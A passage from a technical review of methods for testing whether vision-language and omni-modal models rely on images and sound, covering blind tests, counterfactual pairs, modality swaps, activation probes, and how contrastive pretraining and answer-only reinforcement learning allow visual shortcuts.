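For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, which makes it possible to apply the correction. The figures in the table are calculated as if every question had the full number of options, which is five for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro.

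| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
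| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After the correction, the models keep a little under half of their above-chance accuracy on average. That is still a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision, especially since MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve.

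Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so it gained the most from the images. Its raw retention on these benchmarks is only 0.47 to 0.55, so it would have to keep about 90% of its accuracy on the other three benchmarks to average 70% overall. Its counts also conflict with a central claim of the study, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run, but the conflict is a reason to treat the 70–80% figure as approximate.

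The blind scores may also partly reflect memorization. The prompts named the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy was higher with the name than without it on both benchmarks where this was tested. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learned patterns in these datasets, and possibly some test questions, from public web pages.

### What the text gives away

A general-purpose model's blind score measures how well that model uses the text, so it may greatly underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers. Training a model on the text alone gives a better estimate. Asadi and colleagues did this for ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set.

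On held-out questions, this model outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to findings in X-rays it could not have received. Its base version came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't memorized the test questions.

The result shows that much of the information needed to choose the right option on ReXVQA is in the text, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result is also weak evidence of how well radiologists read X-rays, because the text-only model could learn from 100,000 examples how the benchmark's questions and wrong options were written, and a radiologist has no reason to study those patterns. Early visual question answering had much the same problem, because training and test questions shared the same regularities.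 This experiment did not test whether the frontier models used the same cues as the text-only model.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. This method may miss some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues compared such a prompt with one that left the image out without saying so, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On all three benchmarks, the model was less accurate when asked to guess. In MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

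Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text, but when it answers as if an image were there, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the longer prompt itself may have changed the answers, since it also asked for a reason and contradicted an earlier instruction to use the image. In either case, a designer who relies on guessing prompts alone will probably underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text.

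### Filtering out questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks. They run every model without images, remove each question that any model answers correctly, and then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. When applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

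Scores on the remaining questions were mostly lower. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Much of this filtering would happen even if the text contained no clues to the answers. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). With four options, the figure is 58%. Adding more models would remove still more questions by chance.

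The filter also discards questions on which images helped. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, up from 335 without them. Only about 56 of its correct answers with images were on the 240 questions that B-Clean kept, so its net gain on the removed questions was about 326. Many of the removed questions must have been ones that Gemini 3 Pro needed the image to answer but another model got right without it.

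The remaining questions are also unusual because every candidate model got them wrong without the image. A candidate that gave the same answers with and without images would therefore score zero on them, well below chance. The set probably includes many questions whose text points to the wrong answer and some with incorrect answer keys. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA therefore doesn't mean that it can interpret only 15% of microscope images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not part of the filtering.

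### A panel of 14 models

A later study, *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that text alone helped models much less. The researchers tested 14 models that accept text, pictures and sound on 273 questions, most of them about short video clips. Six were versions of Google's Gemini, from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the other eight included Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy as the researchers removed inputs.

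| Inputs available | Average accuracy | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, pictures and sound | 73.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Text and pictures | 68.1% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Text and sound | 61.2% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Text only | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Question and answer options only | 32.5% | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The corrected figures assume a chance level of 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. The models averaged close to this, 22.9%, when they had pictures and sound but not the question. On this assumption, they scored 16 points above chance with text alone and 49 points above it with all the inputs, so text accounts for about a third of their above-chance accuracy.

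The metric explains part of the difference from the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report. The panel's text-only accuracy is 55% of its full accuracy by the raw ratio but 33% after the correction. The difference disappears almost entirely for Gemini 3 Pro, which has a raw retention of 0.52 and a corrected retention of 0.32 in the panel, within the range of its results on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro.

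For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice of questions matters more. Its corrected retention is 0.29 in the panel but between 0.57 and 0.64 on those three benchmarks. Kang and colleagues chose questions that seemed to need several inputs, and their annotators dropped any whose text already determined the answer. But many medical questions include a written case description, and a model with enough medical knowledge can often infer the likely diagnosis from it. Using the text this way is legitimate, but such questions are a poor test of vision.

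In the panel, the effect of removing an input also depended on which other inputs remained. Removing pictures lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average and removing sound lowered it by 5.7, a total of 18.3, but removing both lowered it by 32.8. The two inputs evidently carry some of the same information, so each can partly make up for the loss of the other. Someone who removed only the pictures would find that the models kept 83% of their accuracy, and could wrongly conclude that pictures hardly matter.

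The more capable models in this panel did not rely more on text. The six Gemini models averaged 80.1% with all inputs and 39.2% with text alone, compared with 69.2% and 42.2% for the other eight. Their corrected retention was therefore lower, at 0.26 against 0.39. The two groups differ in many other ways, and 273 questions is a small sample, but the result is evidence against assuming that a stronger language model will always make less use of visual and audio inputs.

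### What a missing image cannot show

The blind test measures only what a model can do without the image, so a correct answer does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images. A model might infer the likely diagnosis from a patient's history and still change its answer if the X-ray contradicted it. To find out whether it would, researchers have to give the model a different X-ray and check whether its answer changes.

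A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. Training data rarely includes questions about missing images, so the drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. A model may also refuse to answer, which lowers its blind score even if it could have guessed correctly from the text. Many benchmark prompts prevent refusals by requiring an answer, but a model that picks an option may still have detected that the image was missing.

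The result can depend on how researchers remove the image. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 17.5% with the real diagrams, 9.0% with a plain gray picture and 6.8% with no picture. Raw retention, the share of the original score that the model keeps, is therefore 51% with the gray picture and 39% with no picture.

A model's dependence on images at test also does not show that it learned from images in training. Ye and colleagues improved the same model's geometry score by training it without any visual information, and most of the improvement appeared only when it had the real diagrams at test.

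Kang and colleagues try to avoid the unfamiliar condition of a missing input by damaging the pictures instead of removing them. Heavy visual noise lowered the 14 models' accuracy by 11.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing the pictures, even though annotators judged almost 98% of the noisy pictures still interpretable. In a comparison limited to questions whose original answer remained valid, the most harmful kind of visual damage lowered accuracy by 11.0 points for the models and 2.2 for people. The models were evidently using the pictures, but in a way that failed under noise that people could still interpret.

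## Testing reliance by changing an input and reading activations

Changing what an image shows, instead of removing it, tests whether a model uses an image that it does have.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is one question with two images that differ in a single visual fact that changes the correct answer. Goyal and colleagues collected balanced photographs on the same principle, but two photographs always differ in many ways. Ye and colleagues avoid this by generating plots of labeled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and is still the lowest point, so the answer is 6.

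A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly:

pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σ C_a · C_b

N is the number of pairs. C_a is 1 if the answer for the first image is right and 0 if it is wrong, and C_b is defined the same way for the second image.

As with the balanced photographs, a deterministic model that ignores the image must get at least one version wrong, so it scores zero. The answer −1 is wrong for the second plot, 6 is wrong for the first, and any other number is wrong for both. Under ordinary accuracy, a model that always answers −1 would still score 50% on this pair.

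The guarantee does not hold if the model picks its answers at random. A model that ignores the plots and chooses between −1 and 6 by coin flip passes a quarter of the time, the highest pass rate possible with independent random answers. Testers therefore usually have the model give its most probable answer every time.

A pass is strong evidence that the model used the image, but a failure is ambiguous because a model can use a plot and still misread it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B passed 45.5% of 600 pairs that asked for the coordinates of a named point, and it may also have used the image on many of the pairs it failed.

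To narrow down the cause of a failure, Ye and colleagues vary how much help the question gives. The easiest version names the point and marks it with an arrow, the next only names it, and the hardest gives only a description such as "the lowest point". If a model succeeds only with the arrow, it can read coordinates but has trouble finding the point. Ye and colleagues also include pairs in which the image changes but the answer does not, to catch models that react to irrelevant changes.

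### Two older measures

Counterfactual pairs require specially made images. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) instead uses an existing test set, replacing each example's image with one from a randomly chosen example and measuring how far accuracy falls. Unlike a blank picture, the replacement resembles the images the model was trained on.

The accuracy of LXMERT, a pretrained image-text model, fell from 69.0% to 36.5% on visual question answering. But CSS, then the most accurate model on the re-split data described earlier, only dropped from 83.1% to 82.5% on yes/no questions, so it had evidently learned to answer them almost without the image. CSS adds artificial training examples, which also change how often "yes" and "no" are correct in training. When Gat and colleagues gave an older method the same mix of answers, without altering any image or question, its overall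 accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to the 57.9% of CSS, which suggests that the apparent progress had come largely from the answer mix.

When images are replaced at random, some replacements come from examples with the same answer and others from examples with a different answer. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that these two cases can push accuracy in opposite directions, so their effects can partly cancel, and proposes measuring them separately.

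Neither test shows whether a model combines its inputs or just adds up what each suggests separately. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, addressed this by running a trained model on every text in a test set together with every image. They then replaced its score for each original pair with:

additive score = (text's average over all images) + (image's average over all texts) − (overall average)

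The additive scores are provably closer to the model's own scores, in squared error, than any other sum of a text score and an image score. If accuracy falls when the additive scores replace the model's own, the model was using interactions between text and image. In the exclusive-or example with the cup and the plate, every average is the same, so the additive scores can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

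The replacement lowered LXMERT's accuracy on visual question answering from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks with social media posts, such as classifying sentiment, it made essentially no difference to the performance of the best model that could represent interactions. On some of these tasks, that model had outperformed a simple additive one, which most researchers would have taken as evidence that it used interactions.

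An additive model can rely heavily on both inputs, so a small drop does not mean that the model ignores the image. It also does not show that the task needs no interactions, since Hessel and Lee suggest that learning them may take more data or better models.

### Swapping images and sound

A more recent test measures both the effect of each input and the interaction between inputs. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) applied it to omni-modal models, which take text, images and sound, to find out whether a model answers questions about sound from the audio or from the images. Ordinary clips cannot show which it uses, because a cello that is playing, for example, is usually also visible.

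They take two clips for which the same question has different answers. For "Is there a cello sound?", one clip might show and play a cello and the other a trumpet. Combining both images with both soundtracks gives four versions, two of them original and two in which image and sound conflict. For each version, the researchers calculate the answer margin:

m = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive margin means that the model favors "yes". The following margins are invented for illustration:

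| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello image | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Trumpet image | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The main effect of the audio, E_A, is the average change in the margin when the cello sound replaces the trumpet sound. With the cello image the change is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and with the trumpet image it is −0.5 − (−3.5) = 3, so E_A = 2. The main effect of the image, E_V, is the average change in the margin when the cello image replaces the trumpet image. The change is 2 with the cello sound and 4 with the trumpet sound, so E_V = 3.

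The interaction is half the difference between an input's two effects, here (1 − 3)/2 = −1. It is the part of the margins that an additive model could not reproduce.

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the two main effects:

Shortcut Index = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|) = 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. This invented model answers both original clips correctly, so its ordinary accuracy would be perfect. But it answers both conflicting versions based on the image and gets both wrong.

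The index can miss uses of the image. If changing the image raised the margin by 2 with one soundtrack and lowered it by 2 with the other, E_V and the index would both be zero. Ma and Lin therefore also report the image's effect for each soundtrack separately.

They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, HumanOmniV2 (Qwen2.5-Omni with further training) and MiniCPM-o-2.6 (from another model family). The table shows results for 65 questions about the sound of music clips, with two pairs of clips per question.

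| Model | Audio effect | Image effect | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

The researchers calculate the index for each question and then average the results, so the reported index differs slightly from the ratio of the average effects. In all three models, the image affected answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did.

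An index near one half could also come from noise, since a model that reacted randomly to both inputs would score about the same. To check this, Ma and Lin shuffled which clips belonged to which question 1,000 times. The shuffled effects centered on zero, and the real ones fell well outside their range. For questions about the image, where the ideal is 1, the index was between 0.72 and 0.80, so the models adjusted somewhat to the question.

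The figure of one half does not apply to all sounds. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's index was 0.29 and HumanOmniV2's was 0.30.

### Training on the swapped clips

Ma and Lin then used the same swaps as training data. They labeled all four versions according to the soundtrack when the question was about sound, and according to the image when it was about the image. Each image then appears equally often with either answer to a question about sound, so the image no longer helps predict the answer.

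They applied this repair to a Qwen2.5-Omni model they had already fine-tuned. On 128 held-out questions about sound, the model's index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. When the sound and image conflicted, its written answers followed the sound about 43% of the time before the repair and 13.7 percentage points more often afterward. On separate questions about the image, the index rose from 0.71 to 0.87, so the model had learned to choose the input that the question asked about rather than simply to stop using images.

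The repair was incomplete. On the 65 development questions, the average image effect fell from 1.05 to about 0.07, partly because positive and negative effects canceled. The average absolute effect fell from 1.28 to 0.34.

The conflicting clips were essential. Training on the original clips alone reduced the index only about a third as much and did not make written answers follow the sound more often. Hiding one input at random also worked less well, probably because a missing image does not contradict the soundtrack.

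Ma and Lin also tried six variants of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. None removed the shortcut, mainly because image and sound agree in ordinary clips, so a model that identifies a cello from the image earns the same reward as one that identifies it from the sound. Four variants added a judge that scored the model's written description of its inputs. But a description can be accurate even if the answer does not depend on the sound, and one judge credited visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound. Three of the four judges increased the image's effect, and Ma and Lin tested the fourth on too few questions to tell.

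Mixing swapped clips into reinforcement learning lowered the index by only 0.02, while the repair lowered it by 0.36 on the same questions. Each variant ran for 1,000 steps, so a longer run or a better mix might have lowered it further.

The researchers also considered rewarding the model only if its answer reversed when the sound changed and stayed the same when the image changed. In a trial with 179 prompts and four responses to each, no response earned the reward. Once the model had written out its reasoning, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the clip. A model cannot learn from a reward that is always zero, so the researchers did not use it for training.

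### When text and image disagree

In these tests, the question specifies which input should decide the answer, but when a written description contradicts a photograph, it is often less clear which one a model should follow. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that vision-language models usually favored relevant text over an image that contradicted it, and called this "blind faith in text". The preference was stronger in open models than in proprietary ones.

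Other tests show that a model's preference for text or images depends on the task. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, gave six models conflicting text and images in mathematics, science and spatial description. The share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 percentage points across models and tasks.

Models tended to follow the text on simple problems and the image on complex ones. The researchers' summary, Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. With fewer than 10 connections, models relied on the written list. With 32 or more, nearly all answers matched the picture. This may be sensible, because models also tended to favor whichever input they handled better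 alone. But models still made some of their image-only mistakes after the researchers added text that could have corrected them.

Following the text is therefore not always a sign of bias. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer, which adds up the evidence from each input. If the two inputs are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the rule is:

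log odds of an answer = evidence from the image + evidence from the text

Suppose a blurry image alone makes "cat" 73% likely, which is log-odds of about +1, and a caption alone makes "dog" 95% likely, which is about −3. The total is −2, so an ideal observer would say "dog" with 88% confidence. A model gives the text too much weight only if it is more confident in "dog" than that.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) adds a term for a model's general preference for one modality. It attributes much of the apparent bias toward text to stronger evidence in the text. The general preference can amplify or offset the effect of that evidence.

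A model might also answer "dog" because it favors that word, whether it comes from the image or the caption. *The Illusion of Grounding* tests for this by reversing the conflict, so that the image shows a dog and the caption says "cat". A model that follows the text now answers "cat", while one that favors "dog" still answers "dog".

### Reading activations

All these tests look only at a model's outputs. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was independent of the image, even when the image was present. No one can observe this directly, so they constructed labels by comparing the model's responses to the same question with and without the image:

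- An answer counts as "mirage-like" if both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- It counts as "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image expresses uncertainty because the image is missing, or states that the question cannot be answered without it.
- The researchers left out cases in which the model answered confidently both times but the responses differed, because the image might or might not have caused the difference.

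They also had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question. They trained probes on these pairs, using activations from the responses with the image. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets from three benchmarks combined, where guessing would score 50%.

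| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only the words of the response | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe, activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe, difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The linear probe with the image present scored 7 to 9 points higher than the word classifier, which suggests that the activations contain some information beyond the wording. But when the researchers used all their labeled responses instead of just the matched pairs, the word classifier did better, reaching 75.7% and 72.8% compared with the linear probe's 71.4% and 59.0%.

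The high scores in the last row are harder to interpret because the labels come from comparing responses with and without the image, and this probe compares activations under the same two conditions. The probe may largely measure whether the model detected that the image was missing, which is already part of the label.

The labels are also only a rough guide to whether the model used the image. A model might guess "pneumonia" without an X-ray and correctly identify pneumonia from the X-ray when given one. If the two answers are worded similarly, the second is labeled mirage-like even though the model used the X-ray.

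Even with perfect labels, a successful probe would not show that the information it finds determines the answer. The activations might reflect something that merely accompanies mirage-like answers, such as an easy question. Later layers also might not use the information, as may have happened in the depth-ordering test described earlier. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

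To test whether activations play a causal role, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) uses this method to find attention heads (components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on) involved in choosing between conflicting modalities, then shifts those heads' attention toward one modality to test whether this steers the answer. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses a related method to separate heads that push a model toward a false statement in the text from heads that resist it.

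### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what a researcher wants to know about the image.

| Question | Suitable test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need the image? | Blind test, together with a model trained only on the text | Whether a model uses the image when it has one |
| Does the model use the image? | Counterfactual pairs or random replacement | Whether a failure comes from ignoring the image or misreading it |
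| Does an irrelevant image affect the answer? | Two-by-two swap | How the effect arises inside the model |
| Does the model combine the image with other inputs? | Additive approximation or the interaction in a two-by-two swap | Whether the task requires the combination |
| Does the model represent what the image shows? | Probe | Whether that information affects the answer |
| Does that representation affect the answer? | Activation patching or steering | Whether the same holds for other tasks and inputs |

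Suppose a model answers −1 for both plots of K8. Researchers could use a probe trained on other plots to check whether the model's activations for the second plot contain the new x-coordinate, 6. If they do not, the model probably lost the information while processing the image. If they do, researchers could patch activations from the second plot into a run on the first and see at which layers, if any, the answer changes to 6.

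## How pretraining and rewarded answers let a model skip the image

A typical vision-language model goes through several stages of training. Its image encoder often comes from a model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Engineers then connect the encoder to a language model already trained on text, and train the combination to produce text about images. Many then add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. At each stage, a model can do well on the training objective while using only a small part of what the image shows, and in the later stages it can sometimes do well without using the image at all.

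### Matching images with captions

CLIP and similar models learn from a contrastive objective. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their captions. The model turns every image and every caption into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates the similarity s_ij between image i and caption j. The loss for image i is:

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption among the N in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the model separates similar candidates. A second loss does the same from caption to image. A model that gives every caption the same probability has a loss of log₂ N, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

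A model can bring this loss close to zero by finding, for each image, one feature that the image shares with its own caption and no other caption in the batch. If only one photograph in the batch contains a dog, the model can match it to its caption by the dog alone. Also recognizing the breed or the snow in the background would barely lower the loss.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested how much models rely on shortcuts by adding one to image-caption pairs. They overlaid a unique handwritten number on each image and added the same number to the end of each of its five captions, so a model could match every pair by the numbers alone.

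They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch, then tested how well each model found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often a correct match is among the top one, five and ten results in each direction. A perfect score is 600, and both models reached it when the test data also contained the numbers. The table shows their scores on test data without numbers.

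| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Trained with numbers and caption reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

After training with numbers, VSE++ did about as well as random ranking, and CLIP was worse at matching pictures with descriptions than it had been before fine-tuning. In a control experiment, the researchers added numbers to only the images or only the captions, so the numbers could not help with matching. CLIP's score did not fall, and VSE++'s fell slightly at most. The numbers therefore did not hide important content, and their absence at test did no harm unless the model had come to rely on them.

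The researchers also drew the numbers at random from ranges of different sizes, so that several pairs in a batch could share a number. The larger the range, the worse the models did without numbers, as expected from the loss. In a batch of 128 with 128 possible numbers, each pair shares its number with about one other pair on average, so the model still needs some real content to tell them apart. With 8,192 possible numbers, fewer than 2% of the pairs share their number with another pair, so the content is almost redundant.

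Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training loses information even without planted numbers, because captions of the same image mention different details. Their proof that the image's vector cannot keep everything its captions describe assumes that training on one caption removes from the vector whatever that caption leaves out. In practice, each training step changes the encoder only a little, and the image soon comes up again with its other captions, so the vector may lose much less detail.

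The partial remedy in the last column of the table requires the caption's vector to retain enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning. Another method pushes the model toward new features by disturbing the ones it currently uses for matching. This raised fine-tuned CLIP's score on Flickr30k from 436.7 to 495.2 but did not improve VSE++.

Few images on the web come with a unique code that also appears in the caption, so the experiment shows what the objective allows but doesn't measure how much detail an ordinary CLIP model loses. The models also used the image, even if only to read a number. But a language model connected to an encoder can't use whatever the encoder discards. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points to MMVP, a benchmark that links failures of vision-language models to weaknesses in CLIP.

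### Adding images to a trained language model

The language model that receives the encoder's output can already predict text well, and most of the next training stage rewards that ability. The loss is again cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens (words or parts of words) of the target text. At each token, the image can lower the average loss by at most the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image provides about that token beyond what the question and earlier tokens provide.

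Given the question, a model can predict every word of the answer "The color of the umbrella is red" except "red" without the image. If eight colors are equally likely, the image removes 3 bits of uncertainty at "red" and almost none at the other words, an average of about 0.4 bits per word.

The training signal at "red" remains strong because a model that guesses among eight colors is usually wrong. But if the question is about a banana, the language model's guess of "yellow" is nearly always right, so gradient starvation leaves little signal for learning to check the image. A pretrained language model starts with many such guesses.

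*MMRPT* (2025) describes the predictability of captions as a core problem of multimodal pretraining. Its method masks the words that a reader would need the image to guess, then trains the model to fill them in. A text-only language model helps choose these words.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each token in a model's responses depends on the image. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B solve math problems that rely heavily on diagrams. At each token, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions given the real image and those given an uninformative version. Most tokens hardly depended on the image. The few that depended on it were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators.

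Even a model that reads diagrams perfectly would produce many tokens that depend little on the image, because once it has correctly written "angle B is 50 degrees", it can take the number from its own text later. Such tokens therefore don't show by themselves that the model neglected the diagrams. Whether it gets the few tokens that depend heavily on the image right matters more.

Zheng and colleagues name the strong language model as one of three main causes of over-reliance on text, along with the training data and the training objectives. As evidence, they replaced the images in MMMU-Pro with white rectangles. With four answer options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 34.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter version's fell from 57.8% to 40.2%. The smaller model kept 42% of its above-chance accuracy and the larger one 46%. These results show that both models can answer many questions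 from text, but they don't establish that the strong language model is the reason. To test that, researchers would have to connect the same image encoder to language models with different amounts of text training and keep everything else the same.

### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks each final answer against the correct one. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), converts the reward R_i of each response into an advantage:

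A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of five responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct responses then have an advantage of about +1.2 and the wrong ones about −0.8. Training makes every token in a correct response more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely, but limits how far the model can change in one step.

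The reward does not depend on how the model found the answer. In one problem that Huang and colleagues discuss, the text gives a circle with center O, where AC is parallel to OB and angle BOC is 50°. The model has to find angle OAB. The intended solution uses the diagram, which shows that OA and OB are both radii. But the answer is 25°, so a model that halves the only number in the question earns the same reward.

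Correct and incorrect steps in a response all receive the same advantage. If the model reads the diagram correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, training discourages the correct reading too.

### Learning geometry from gray rectangles

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from RLVR depends on having images in training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 steps, updating only the language model and rewarding only correct answers. They gave one group of models the real diagrams and the others a caption, no image or a plain gray canvas instead. The table shows how much each group improved on 601 test questions, averaged over three runs. Before training, the model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them.

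| Input during training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 points | 100% | 3.6 points |
| Captions | 17.1 points | 72% | 3.7 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 57% | 4.4 points |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 points | 52% | 3.2 points |

Training on gray canvases produced about half the improvement that training on real diagrams did. For the 7B model, the share was 78% (19.3 of 24.8 points), with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. The 7B figure comes from a single run per condition, so it is weak evidence that the share grows with model size.

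A model can earn some reward without diagrams because the text is sometimes enough. But most of what the 3B model learned this way helped only when it had the diagrams at test time. It may have improved at the later steps of a solution, such as choosing the right equation. Those steps are of little use until the model has read the values from the diagram.

Training may also have taught the model to state its answer in a form that the program could recognize, but this can't account for the whole effect. On the 497 questions where the untrained model had already given a recognizable answer, training with gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

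In tests on matched pairs of plots, the 3B models' pair accuracy at reading the coordinate of a point marked by an arrow rose by 14.3 points after training on real diagrams and by 13.8 after training on gray canvases. When the question only named the point and the model had to find it, pair accuracy rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. The real diagrams improved geometry scores by a further 11 points, but they did little for the 3B models' ability to locate something in a plot. The 7B model improved slightly, by 3.5 points, at locating named points after training on real diagrams.

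### Better scores and worse grounding

Longer training on real diagrams even weakened a skill the model already had. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps in two separate runs, this time also updating the image encoder. The table shows its accuracy on Geometry3K and its pair accuracy at locating and reading named points.

| Training step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Named points, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 2 |
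|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 45.0% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |

Judged only by its geometry score, the model made a large and lasting improvement, but that score didn't show how many individual answers changed. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the model gained only three correct answers overall, while its answers to 137 of the 601 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

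The cause of the decline is unclear. Compared with the 100-step experiments, these runs were longer, updated the encoder, used unfiltered problems and rewarded format as well as correctness. Any of these changes could have contributed. The drop of four to five points from the untrained model is also modest.

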